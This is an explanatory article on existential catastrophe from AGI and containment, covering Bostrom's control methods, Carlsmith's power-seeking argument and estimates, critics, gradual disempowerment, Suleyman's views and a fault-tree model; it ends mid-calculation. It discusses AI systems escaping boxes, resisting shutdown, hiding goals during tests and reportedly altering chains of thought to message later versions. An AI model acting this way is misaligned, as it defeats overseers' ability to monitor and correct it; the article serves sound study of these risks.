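# Existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence and the idea of preventing it by containment

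## What existential catastrophe, superintelligence and containment mean

An existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, caused by an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work or by a more capable successor. Most proposals for making such a system safe rely on either alignment, which means making its goals and behaviour fit what people intend, or containment, which means limiting what it can do to the outside world, whatever its goals are. Containment could include running the system on isolated machines or keeping control of its power supply. The idea is about as old as serious discussion of thinking machines, and researchers have argued for decades about whether it could work on a system much more intelligent than the people containing it.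 In 2026, security incidents at AI developers added some practical examples to that debate.

### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by their scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called those that are both global and terminal existential risks. The bad outcome of such a risk would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Whether something counts as a risk also depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom includes the first atomic explosion because some people worried then that it would ignite the atmosphere, although this later turned out to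 be physically impossible.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the core of the definition and named four ways the future could go permanently wrong. Humanity might die out early. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities close to the highest feasible level. It might reach maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it without such flaws but later ruin its prospects. To explain why these outcomes differ from other catastrophes, Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the greater loss lies between the two wars, because the deaths of the last 1% would also end almost all of the history that humanity could still have had. He thought most people see a greater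 loss between peace and the first war.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly in *The precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Such a catastrophe leaves a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation permanently stuck in a terrible form. The post *Are existential risks just about humanity?* discusses a passage in which Ord adds that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*.

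Extinction and a permanent loss of human control are different outcomes, and AI could in principle cause either. In Bostrom's early example of extinction, people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the whole solar system into a giant computer to get the answer, killing everyone. As an example of lost control, Ord's chapter on AI, reproduced in the post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, mentions *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from harm so thoroughly that they leave them almost nothing to do. Humanity survives but loses the power to choose a different future. Ord thinks that such a loss, if permanent, could easily be an existential catastrophe.

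An AI takeover, in which AI seizes power against humanity's will, could lead to an existential catastrophe but would not have to be one. Ord considers takeover the most plausible route to such a catastrophe, but allows that a system which took control might, with luck, leave people with a good or decent outcome. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) accepts that even the replacement of humans by another kind of entity need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new entities are intelligent and sentient.

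Greaves also rejects any definition based on extinction alone. Analysts worry just as much about outcomes such as an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and some ethical views that see no enormous loss in extinction would still condemn such a regime. But someone living shortly after a worldwide takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, since the new rule might prove short-lived. The same difficulty applies to containment, because an escape that people can reverse, however deadly, is a different class of event from one they cannot.

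### From AGI to superintelligence

Researchers use the term artificial *general* intelligence to distinguish the goal of broad, human-like ability from narrow programs, such as one that only plays chess. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). This definition does not specify how such an intellect works or what it runs on.

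The step from human-level AI to superintelligence matters a great deal for containment. Societies have long guarded prisons, banks and military secrets against able and determined people, and a single human-level system would be a roughly comparable adversary. But they have no experience guarding anything against a system more intelligent than both the people who design the safeguards and the people who operate them.

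There may also be little time between the two stages. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) expected that once people had a machine good enough at design, they could set it to work on an even better machine, and that an "explosion" would follow. The better-known version of this idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. If anything like this happens, a barrier that engineers have tested against an AGI may soon have to hold something much more capable.

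The boundary between the two is also not sharp. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind would probably not arrive at human insight even after a thousand years of high-speed thought. An AGI on fast hardware could be superhuman in the weak sense while still reasoning much as people do, and the people containing it would already face an opponent with far more time to think.

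### Containment and alignment

Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An aligned system might do little damage even with access to most of the world's computers, as long as its goals were right. Containment doesn't depend on the system's values, so a contained system with terrible goals might still do little damage while the barriers held. The strictest form of containment is boxing, which means running a system in isolation, with few or no channels to the outside.

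Containment is meant to stop an AI system from seizing power, so it helps less when people hand over power voluntarily. Ord describes a gradual shift in which people give AI systems an ever-increasing share of power. Containment cannot prevent this if the people responsible for it keep loosening the restrictions because the systems are useful.

Containment and alignment both appear in early writing on the subject. In 1951 Alan Turing considered keeping thinking machines "in a subservient position, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Even if this worked, he thought, people should feel greatly humbled as a species. He was less hopeful in another text that year, where he wrote that at some stage we should have to expect the machines to take control (listed in the timeline of early arguments in Muehlhauser, 2012,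 *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good's 1959 report was closer to what is now called alignment. Good wrote that whether the intelligence explosion led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

Six years later Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often leave out this condition, as an article in Gizmodo points out, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The condition links motives to control. Docility concerns what the machine is disposed to do, and Good expected people to learn the means of control from the machine itself. They would find out how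 to contain it only if it were already willing to help, and in that case they would have much less need to contain it.

By the early 1990s, Vinge and the engineer Eric Drexler openly disagreed about confining superhuman machines. According to Vinge, Drexler held that people could confine such machines so as to examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", because a mind that thinks vastly faster than its keepers has the equivalent of years to find a way out. He also counted building rules into the machine's mind as confinement, whereas later writers usually treat it as work on the machine's motives.

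In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof" arrangement in which superhuman systems develop inside sealed simulated worlds, but he doubted that anyone could learn much from such systems without creating a leak. Two papers in 2012 treated containment as a research problem. In one, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy borrowed from computer security the confinement problem, which is the problem of stopping a program from leaking information. In the other, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote about controlling an oracle, an AI that only answers questions and so loses less usefulness when isolated than a system that has to act. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classified control methods, and later discussions still use that classification.

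### Bostrom's classification of control methods

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains the problem Bostrom starts from. An employer who wants an employee to carry out the employer's wishes faces what economists call a principal-agent problem, and a developer faces a new version of it with an AI. Bostrom does not think the developer can rely on watching how the AI behaves. The remaining approaches are capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

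| Class | Method | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Keeps interaction between the system and the outside world to a minimum | A computer with no network connection, whose answers appear on one supervised screen |
| Capability control | Incentives | Arranges the system's surroundings so that cooperation pays | Cryptographic reward tokens that the developer releases only for cooperative work |
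| Capability control | Stunting | Limits the system's abilities or its information | Slow hardware and a small, selected library |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Tests the system without its knowledge and shuts it down if it crosses a line | A decoy file that no honest task requires, with automatic shutdown if the system opens it |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Writes down the rules or goals the system must follow | Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics |
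| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Gives the system modest aims with a narrow reach | A system that aims only to answer the present question and otherwise to change as little as possible |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Gives the system a procedure for working out the right goals | "Coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster |
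| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Starts from a mind with acceptable motives and makes it more intelligent | A computer emulation of a trustworthy person's brain, which engineers then enhance |

Capability control is close in meaning to containment, though it includes incentives, which are an awkward fit. Confinement restrains a system whatever its goals, while a reward works only if the system values the reward and expects the developer to keep controlling it. Bostrom also discusses a related but more exotic method, anthropic capture, which relies on the system thinking it may be in a simulation whose makers will reward good conduct.

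Boxing and stunting may both leave a developer with an AI of little value. An AI must interact with the world to be useful, but a very capable one may infer a lot from a little information, so making it safe may require severe restrictions. A tripwire leaves the system's abilities intact until it detects a problem, after which safety depends on whether the shutdown works. Motivation selection has gaps too, and Burden and colleagues observe that Yudkowsky's formula is unclear about how much agreement among people it requires.

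Capability control and motivation selection can be combined. A developer can box an oracle to deny it the means of pursuing any aim beyond answering questions, and also try to make it domestic, so that it has no such aim. Bostrom recommends capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection.

### Containing a system and containing a technology

Every method in the table acts on a particular developer's system. Containing a technology can also mean keeping the knowledge, the materials or the finished product from spreading. Bostrom used the word this way in 2002, when he found it hard to see how anyone could contain the information generated by open biotechnology research, even if the danger was grave. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has since used the word more broadly to include controlling whole technologies.

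Vinge was pessimistic about both questions. He doubted that superhuman AI could be prevented altogether, because automation gives competitors such economic and military advantages that forbidding advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Succeeding at one of these tasks does not ensure success at the other. A company could box its own superintelligence perfectly while a less careful rival built one with no box. *Superintelligence 13* raises this possibility and compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for a better solution. Governments could also restrict the technology to a few laboratories, and one of them could still lose control of a system. The history of arms control is evidence about whether states can stop a technology from spreading, while accidents at high-security biological laboratories are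 evidence about whether an institution can keep something dangerous inside a building.

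## The argument that AGI could cause an existential catastrophe

The best-known argument that AGI could cause an existential catastrophe is that a capable AI system with the wrong goals would have reason to gain power over people, almost regardless of what those goals were, and that people might not be able to take the power back. Philosophers disagree about how strong this argument is. AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without any system trying to seize power, and containment would do much less to prevent that.

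### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. The short labels for the premises come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument.

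*Possibility* is the premise that developers will be able to build, at an affordable cost, systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The premise also requires that these systems make and carry out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. This requires less than superintelligence, because a system would need to excel at only a few such tasks. *Incentives* is the premise that there will be strong reasons to build these systems, mainly because many valuable jobs seem to require planning.

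In *Alignment Difficulty*, Carlsmith claims that building a system that never seeks power in unintended ways will be much harder than building one that would seek power but still looks attractive to deploy. He does not claim that developers will be unable to build such a safe system. Developers might deploy the unsafe system because it hid its goals, because they overestimated their ability to control it, or because they feared falling behind a competitor.

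*Power-Seeking* is the premise that some deployed systems will then seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. *Disempowerment* is the premise that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and *Catastrophe* is the premise that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Humans could lose power even if no single AI system ruled the world, because many systems could compete with each other while humans had no say. Chimpanzees have no say today, even though no single person rules the world.

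### Why different goals give similar reasons to seek power

Power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek it, even if they did not hate people. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Carlsmith repeats five examples from Bostrom. A system has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot work towards its goal once people have switched it off. It has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because it would stop pursuing the present one if people changed it. Greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources such as money and computing power would also help it succeed.

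A system with a flawed goal does not necessarily threaten humanity. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. This could do serious harm, but the danger would be much greater if the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take back the grid. Carlsmith contrasts this behaviour with a nuclear accident, in which radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively work against the people cleaning it up.

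Some simple experimental evidence supports instrumental convergence. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked away ramps that were useful only to their opponents. OpenAI was not trying to discourage this behaviour, so the experiment illustrates the incentive but does not show that the behaviour would persist if developers trained against it. Carlsmith allows that developers might be able to train systems that plan well but never consider seizing power.

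### How Carlsmith reaches his estimate

Carlsmith gives each premise a conditional probability, which is how likely he thinks it is if all the earlier premises are true. The running total below is the probability that every premise up to that point is true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running total | What could make the premise false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | AI progress is too slow |
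| Incentives | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems do the work without planning |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 21% | Training removes most power-seeking, and tests reveal the rest |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 14% | People respond well to earlier and smaller failures |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | People stop the failures from growing |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems that take over create a good future |

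The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in a note without new figures for the separate premises.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Doubling only the two 40% figures would raise it to about 20%. He also notes that people may be reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%, so dividing an argument into more premises tends to lower the total. But AI could seize power even if a premise were false, he adds, which makes the total a lower bound. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that do not centre on power-seeking by AI, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. It is one person's judgement, and surveys give a better idea of the range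 of expert opinion.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, is far more pessimistic. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, these would very likely be the wrong ones, and the expected result of building it with anything like current methods is human extinction. Part of the difference is that MIRI assumes someone builds a superintelligence, while Carlsmith's 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody can build even his less demanding systems by 2070. But assuming they can be built would raise his figure only to about 8%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how hard alignment is, how capable the systems would be, and whether people could recover from a failure.

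### What the critics dispute

Thorstad distinguishes three versions of instrumental convergence. *Goal Realization* is the claim that things such as power would help agents achieve many different goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many agents would try to get those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would try to get so much of them that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. Thorstad thinks the argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but its defenders have not established it and often argue only for Goal Realization. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

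For the argument to work, a system would have to care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that it was willing to accept the disempowerment of everyone. Defenders often point out that developers are likely to build misaligned systems, but a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. Thorstad finds the existing examples of misalignment much milder than the argument requires. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

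Thorstad expects more capable systems to understand instructions better than these simple agents did. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up the research, and the model refused for sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. The answer shows that the model could explain why the plan was wrong, but a system that carries out long tasks on its own might not act on such explanations. Carlsmith made the related point in 2021 that a system programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win because it had become more intelligent and learned what people mean by "good". Even so, Thorstad is right that a small flaw in a system's goals is not enough to make a catastrophe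 likely.

Other researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematics. Thorstad examines a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. V\* is the total reward the agent would get by acting as well as possible from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. E is an average over the different rewards the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has a lot of power if it is well placed to achieve whatever goal it turns out to have.

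Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards, a state with more options gives the agent at least as much power as one with fewer. Suppose an agent that stays on can reach either of two outcomes, while shutdown leads to only a third. In four of the six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, the agent has to stay on to get the highest reward.

Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he doubts that it supports the conclusion about catastrophe. An agent could put itself in the best possible position to save whales without wanting to disempower anyone. Engineers could also change the count of options by adding a large network of harmless states that the agent could enter but never leave, where it would only count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents should then enter that network. If a clever agent would instead notice that these states are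 much alike, then counting options is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

Thorstad's most serious objection is that the proof counts every way of rearranging the rewards equally, but developers select for some goals and against others when training AI. He compares this to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The person could harm her in many other ways too, but counting those does not make the person any more likely to do one of them.

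The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad summarises, also doubts that people can predict dangerous power-seeking without assuming more about what a system wants. Gallow agrees that a superintelligent agent may tend to keep its options open, but argues that disempowering humans could remove some of them, for example by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

Disempowerment is also a weak premise by Carlsmith's own figures. He thinks people may be able to contain and correct even quite harmful failures, and he notes that accidents at nuclear power plants led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. Adam Bales, another philosopher Thorstad cites, distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. But Carlsmith does not think people can rely on warnings, because people have known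 about climate change for decades without solving it. A more capable system would also be better at predicting which attempts people would detect, so obvious failures might become rarer as the danger grew.

### Carlsmith's later version of the argument

Carlsmith has since conceded part of the criticism. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he writes that he was too vague about instrumental convergence in some of his earlier work. Seeking power has to be a system's best choice overall, given everything it wants and everything it could do instead, not just something it has some reason to do.

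Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with about a 50% chance of success. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears prison. She may have a reason to steal and still decide not to. An AI system would face the same kind of choice, and Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether even a superintelligence would usually choose to seize power.

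The traditional argument is stronger if the system has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith imagines a system that could take over very easily and in many different ways. It would have little reason to worry about failure and could probably find a method that did not conflict with its scruples, so even a slight preference for taking over would be enough. This partly answers Thorstad's bank example, but it depends on the system's scruples. A system that disliked only lying and killing might find an acceptable way to take over, but one that wanted people to keep control of their own future would not.

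Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any AI system from gaining such an advantage. His terms motivation control and option control correspond roughly to Bostrom's motivation selection and capability control. Societies use both kinds of control against crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Containment is a form of option control. If containment made a takeover less likely to succeed, a system would have less reason to attempt one, so it could help even when developers were unsure about the system's motives.

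### Sudden takeover

People who propose containment usually have a sudden takeover in mind. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this kind of risk "decisive", meaning that a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or irreversible decline. Whether or not a system could physically cause extinction, it would have to act on the world to take over, for example by copying itself onto more computers, getting money, persuading people to help it or gaining control of factories and weapons.

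Containment could prevent this kind of catastrophe by denying the system those means while people still had the advantage. But it would have to hold for as long as the system remained dangerous. Carlsmith points out that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services, and might behave well for years until trying to seize power became worth the risk. By then, its owners might have come to trust it and removed the barriers.

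### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI system has to rebel. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of US output goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose their main source of income, and the economy would have less reason to produce what they wanted.

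Governments could change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might be able to do the same. It could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders, with machines that would not.

The changes could reinforce each other. Companies could use their wealth from AI to lobby for weaker rules, which would let them gain more. A government could respond to unemployment by giving everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for money while it depended less on them. In the milder version, people remain rich but no longer influence important decisions. In the more extreme version, they cannot afford land, energy or other necessities, because AI systems use these resources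 more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually lead to human extinction.

Containing individual systems would not prevent this kind of catastrophe. Each AI could do what its owner asked, using only the access its owner had given it, so there would be no escape to stop. Aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not be enough either. Competition would also discourage containment, since companies that insisted on strict human oversight could lose business to less strict competitors. Governments might slow the process by reserving many jobs and decisions for people, but this would require restricting how a whole society used AI.

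### Accumulated damage

Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The harms include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. None of them would be an existential catastrophe alone, but a society with little trust in its institutions, an unstable economy and insecure computer networks might not recover from a crisis it could otherwise have survived. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment, and argues that this overlooks damage that can build up beforehand.

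This differs from gradual disempowerment because it ends in collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen in an economy that still appeared to be thriving. Containing an advanced system would do little in either case, because many different systems would cause the damage, including some much less capable than AGI, and people would be using them openly. Containment could remove a particular source of harm, such as a system that was unusually good at cyberattacks. But as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out about gradual loss of control, much of the risk management would have to happen in society, for example by managing how people adopt AI and ensuring that those who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

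People might also resist either process before it became irreversible. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as the main cause of social change. He thinks they include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them, such as political opposition. This criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider attempts to protect people through governments and culture but concentrate on how these could fail. Jedlička does not think resistance would necessarily make the future peaceful. Expectations about advanced AI might cause a major social conflict before the technology arrived, just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the panic that ruins it.

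### Deliberate use by people

AI could also help a group of people cause an existential catastrophe on purpose. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a view they call the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first state or company to build a superintelligence could use it to speed up AI research until no competitor could catch up, and then to develop weapons that would easily defeat every rival. It might then be able to control the world permanently. If its rule were oppressive, that would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

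The dominance doctrine assumes that the system's operators can control it. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the main difference from what they call the extinction doctrine, which predicts that people will lose control of superintelligence. Successful containment would therefore not prevent this kind of catastrophe and could even make it easier to cause, because a ruler could use the system with less fear that it would turn against them. Good security might still keep terrorists or a hostile government from stealing the system, but it would not protect anyone from the people already in charge of it.

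## The case for containment and the human advantages it assumes

The main reason to rely on containment is that nobody can yet verify an advanced AI system's goals, whereas a limit on what the system can do should work whatever its goals are. This argument applies to takeovers by AI, but not to gradual disempowerment or deliberate misuse by people. It also depends on people having certain advantages over the system and keeping them for as long as it is dangerous.

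### Why limits may be easier to trust than motives

Developers learn about a system's goals mostly by watching how it behaves in tests. According to the forum post *Is alignment even falsifiable?*, such tests can show that a system is misaligned but may never show that it is aligned. One bad action is enough to reveal a problem, but a system that passes all 1,000 of its safety tests might share its developers' aims or might only be going along with them for now.

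If a system passes 1,000 tests without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only in situations like those in the tests. The most important situation is one in which the system could really take power, and no developer can safely test that.

Developers can also read a system's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current systems write out before they answer, but this helps only if the record is reliable. In September 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told CNBC that OpenAI had found evidence of systems altering their own chains of thought to leave messages for later versions of themselves. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* quotes him as saying "we don't know why".

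Some researchers are more hopeful about alignment, including Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. According to Reed's (2026) summary of Irving's June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he thinks that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI advances from human level to superintelligence.

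Containing an AI is closer to ordinary engineering than aligning it is. A developer can check whether a computer has a network connection, and can pay security experts to attack a barrier before relying on it. The forum post *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?* argues that containment is simpler than alignment, and that because an AI has to influence the outside world to pose a risk, strict isolation could almost eliminate the danger of it leaking out. The argument is convincing only for a system at most about as capable as the experts who test the barrier.

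Containment could also let developers recover from their mistakes. If they gave a contained system the wrong goals, they could shut it down, study what went wrong and try again, as long as the barrier worked. They might not be able to correct the same mistake in an unrestricted superintelligence.

People can pursue both containment and alignment. A barrier that sometimes fails could still be valuable if it stopped some systems whose motives developers had misjudged.

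### Suleyman's argument that containment comes first

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asked how people would contain, "let alone align", a system meant to keep getting smarter than them. Because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, people would have to contain and align it constantly and "in perpetuity". Every company and government would have to take part, and people would still have to deal with criminals and reckless amateurs.

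Suleyman admits that he does not know how to do this. He writes that no AI developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer, and he invites anyone who disagrees to correct him. In an earlier essay, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, he wrote that containing powerful technologies did not look possible but "must be possible". Needing a solution is a good reason to look for one, but it is not evidence that one exists.

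On 7 January 2026 Suleyman argued on X that the AI industry was focusing on alignment too early. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote, as NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports. He wrote that without enforceable limits, alignment is little more than "asking nicely". The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is* states more directly his view that containment has to come before alignment.

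This order makes sense if developers cannot check whether alignment has worked, because they then need protection in case it has not. But people can sometimes steer something they cannot control, just as a manager may easily get a loyal employee to do the work without being able to physically restrain them.

Suleyman told Bloomberg that containment and alignment were both "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. He also said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us". Treating containment as the main protection therefore goes further than Suleyman does, and further than Bostrom, who recommends capability control only as a supplement.

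Suleyman proposes building what he calls humanist superintelligence: systems that would mostly work in a single field, such as medicine, with real limits on their autonomy. He expects them to be easier to contain than a system that can do everything. This may be sensible, but it partly avoids the question of how to contain a general superintelligence, which another company might still build.

Microsoft AI has since published a draft rulebook for its models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the draft calls the models "subordinate, aligned, and contained" and forbids them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning from reviewers. Under the draft, a model that cannot finish a task without breaking a rule should fail the task.

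These rules are closer to alignment than to containment, despite the word "contained", because they work only if the model obeys them. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* describes an interview in which Suleyman gave examples that better fit the usual meaning of containment, such as deciding which tools a system can use and keeping it inside its intended environment. Those limits can work without the system's cooperation if the system does not control the software or hardware that enforces them.

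### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) show more precisely where containment fits into the overall risk. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how a complex system such as a nuclear power plant could fail. The accident goes at the top, and each layer below shows what could cause the events in the layer above. Causes are joined by an AND gate if all of them must occur together, or by an OR gate if any one is enough.

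The model covers a takeover that starts when people create a "seed AI" that can improve itself. A series of increasingly intelligent systems follows, which Barrett and Baum call a takeoff. The resulting superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. This can happen only if six conditions all hold. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they think many of the quantities are too uncertain, so the figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

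| Condition | What could make it false | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | Physics rules it out, or people are not capable of creating it | 80% |
| People create a seed AI | Nobody builds one, perhaps because review boards stop the riskiest projects | 80% |
| Containment fails | People limit the system's self-improvement, isolate it, or use other AI systems to stop it | 100% without containment, 10% with it |
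| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Alignment succeeds | 50% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Greater intelligence leads it to become cooperative | 90% |
| Nothing deters the superintelligence | Someone convinces it that causing a catastrophe is against its interests | 90% |

Since the catastrophe needs all six conditions, preventing any one of them would prevent it. Perfect containment would do this, but so would a worldwide ban on seed AI that everyone obeyed. The fault tree therefore shows that containment could work as the main protection, but not that it is the best choice. That depends on whether containment is easier to achieve, or can be checked more reliably, than the alternatives.

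Barrett and Baum also define containment broadly, as any measure that restricts an AI so that no superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. They call restrictions in the AI's own hardware or software "confinement", such as boxing it or building it as an oracle. Containment can also include enhancing human abilities so that people keep up, or using one AI to police others. The last option would depend on the policing AI being willing to stop the others.

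Because containment is defined so widely, the claim that successful containment prevents this catastrophe is partly true by definition. Containment in this sense would still succeed if a superintelligence escaped from its isolated computer but people stopped it before it gained a decisive advantage. Showing that a sealed computer would hold a system for a year establishes much less than the fault tree requires.

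The tree divides containment into takeoff limits, which stop a system from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment, which restricts it afterwards. Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how the two combine. They first write that containment fails if either measure fails, but then that a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage if the system takes off *and* nobody contains the result. Only the second version fits their definition, because if takeoff limits work, there is no superintelligence to contain.

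Superintelligence containment can fail because the system escapes or because its developer never tries to contain it. Barrett and Baum suggest that a developer might be unable to contain its system, expect containment to fail, or want the system to gain a decisive advantage. Review boards could require containment, but a board in one country might have no authority over projects elsewhere and might not know about secret ones.

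### How much containment could reduce the risk

If the conditions are independent, meaning that one being true does not make another more or less likely, the overall risk is the product of their probabilities. With the illustrative figures and no containment, it is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26, or about 26%

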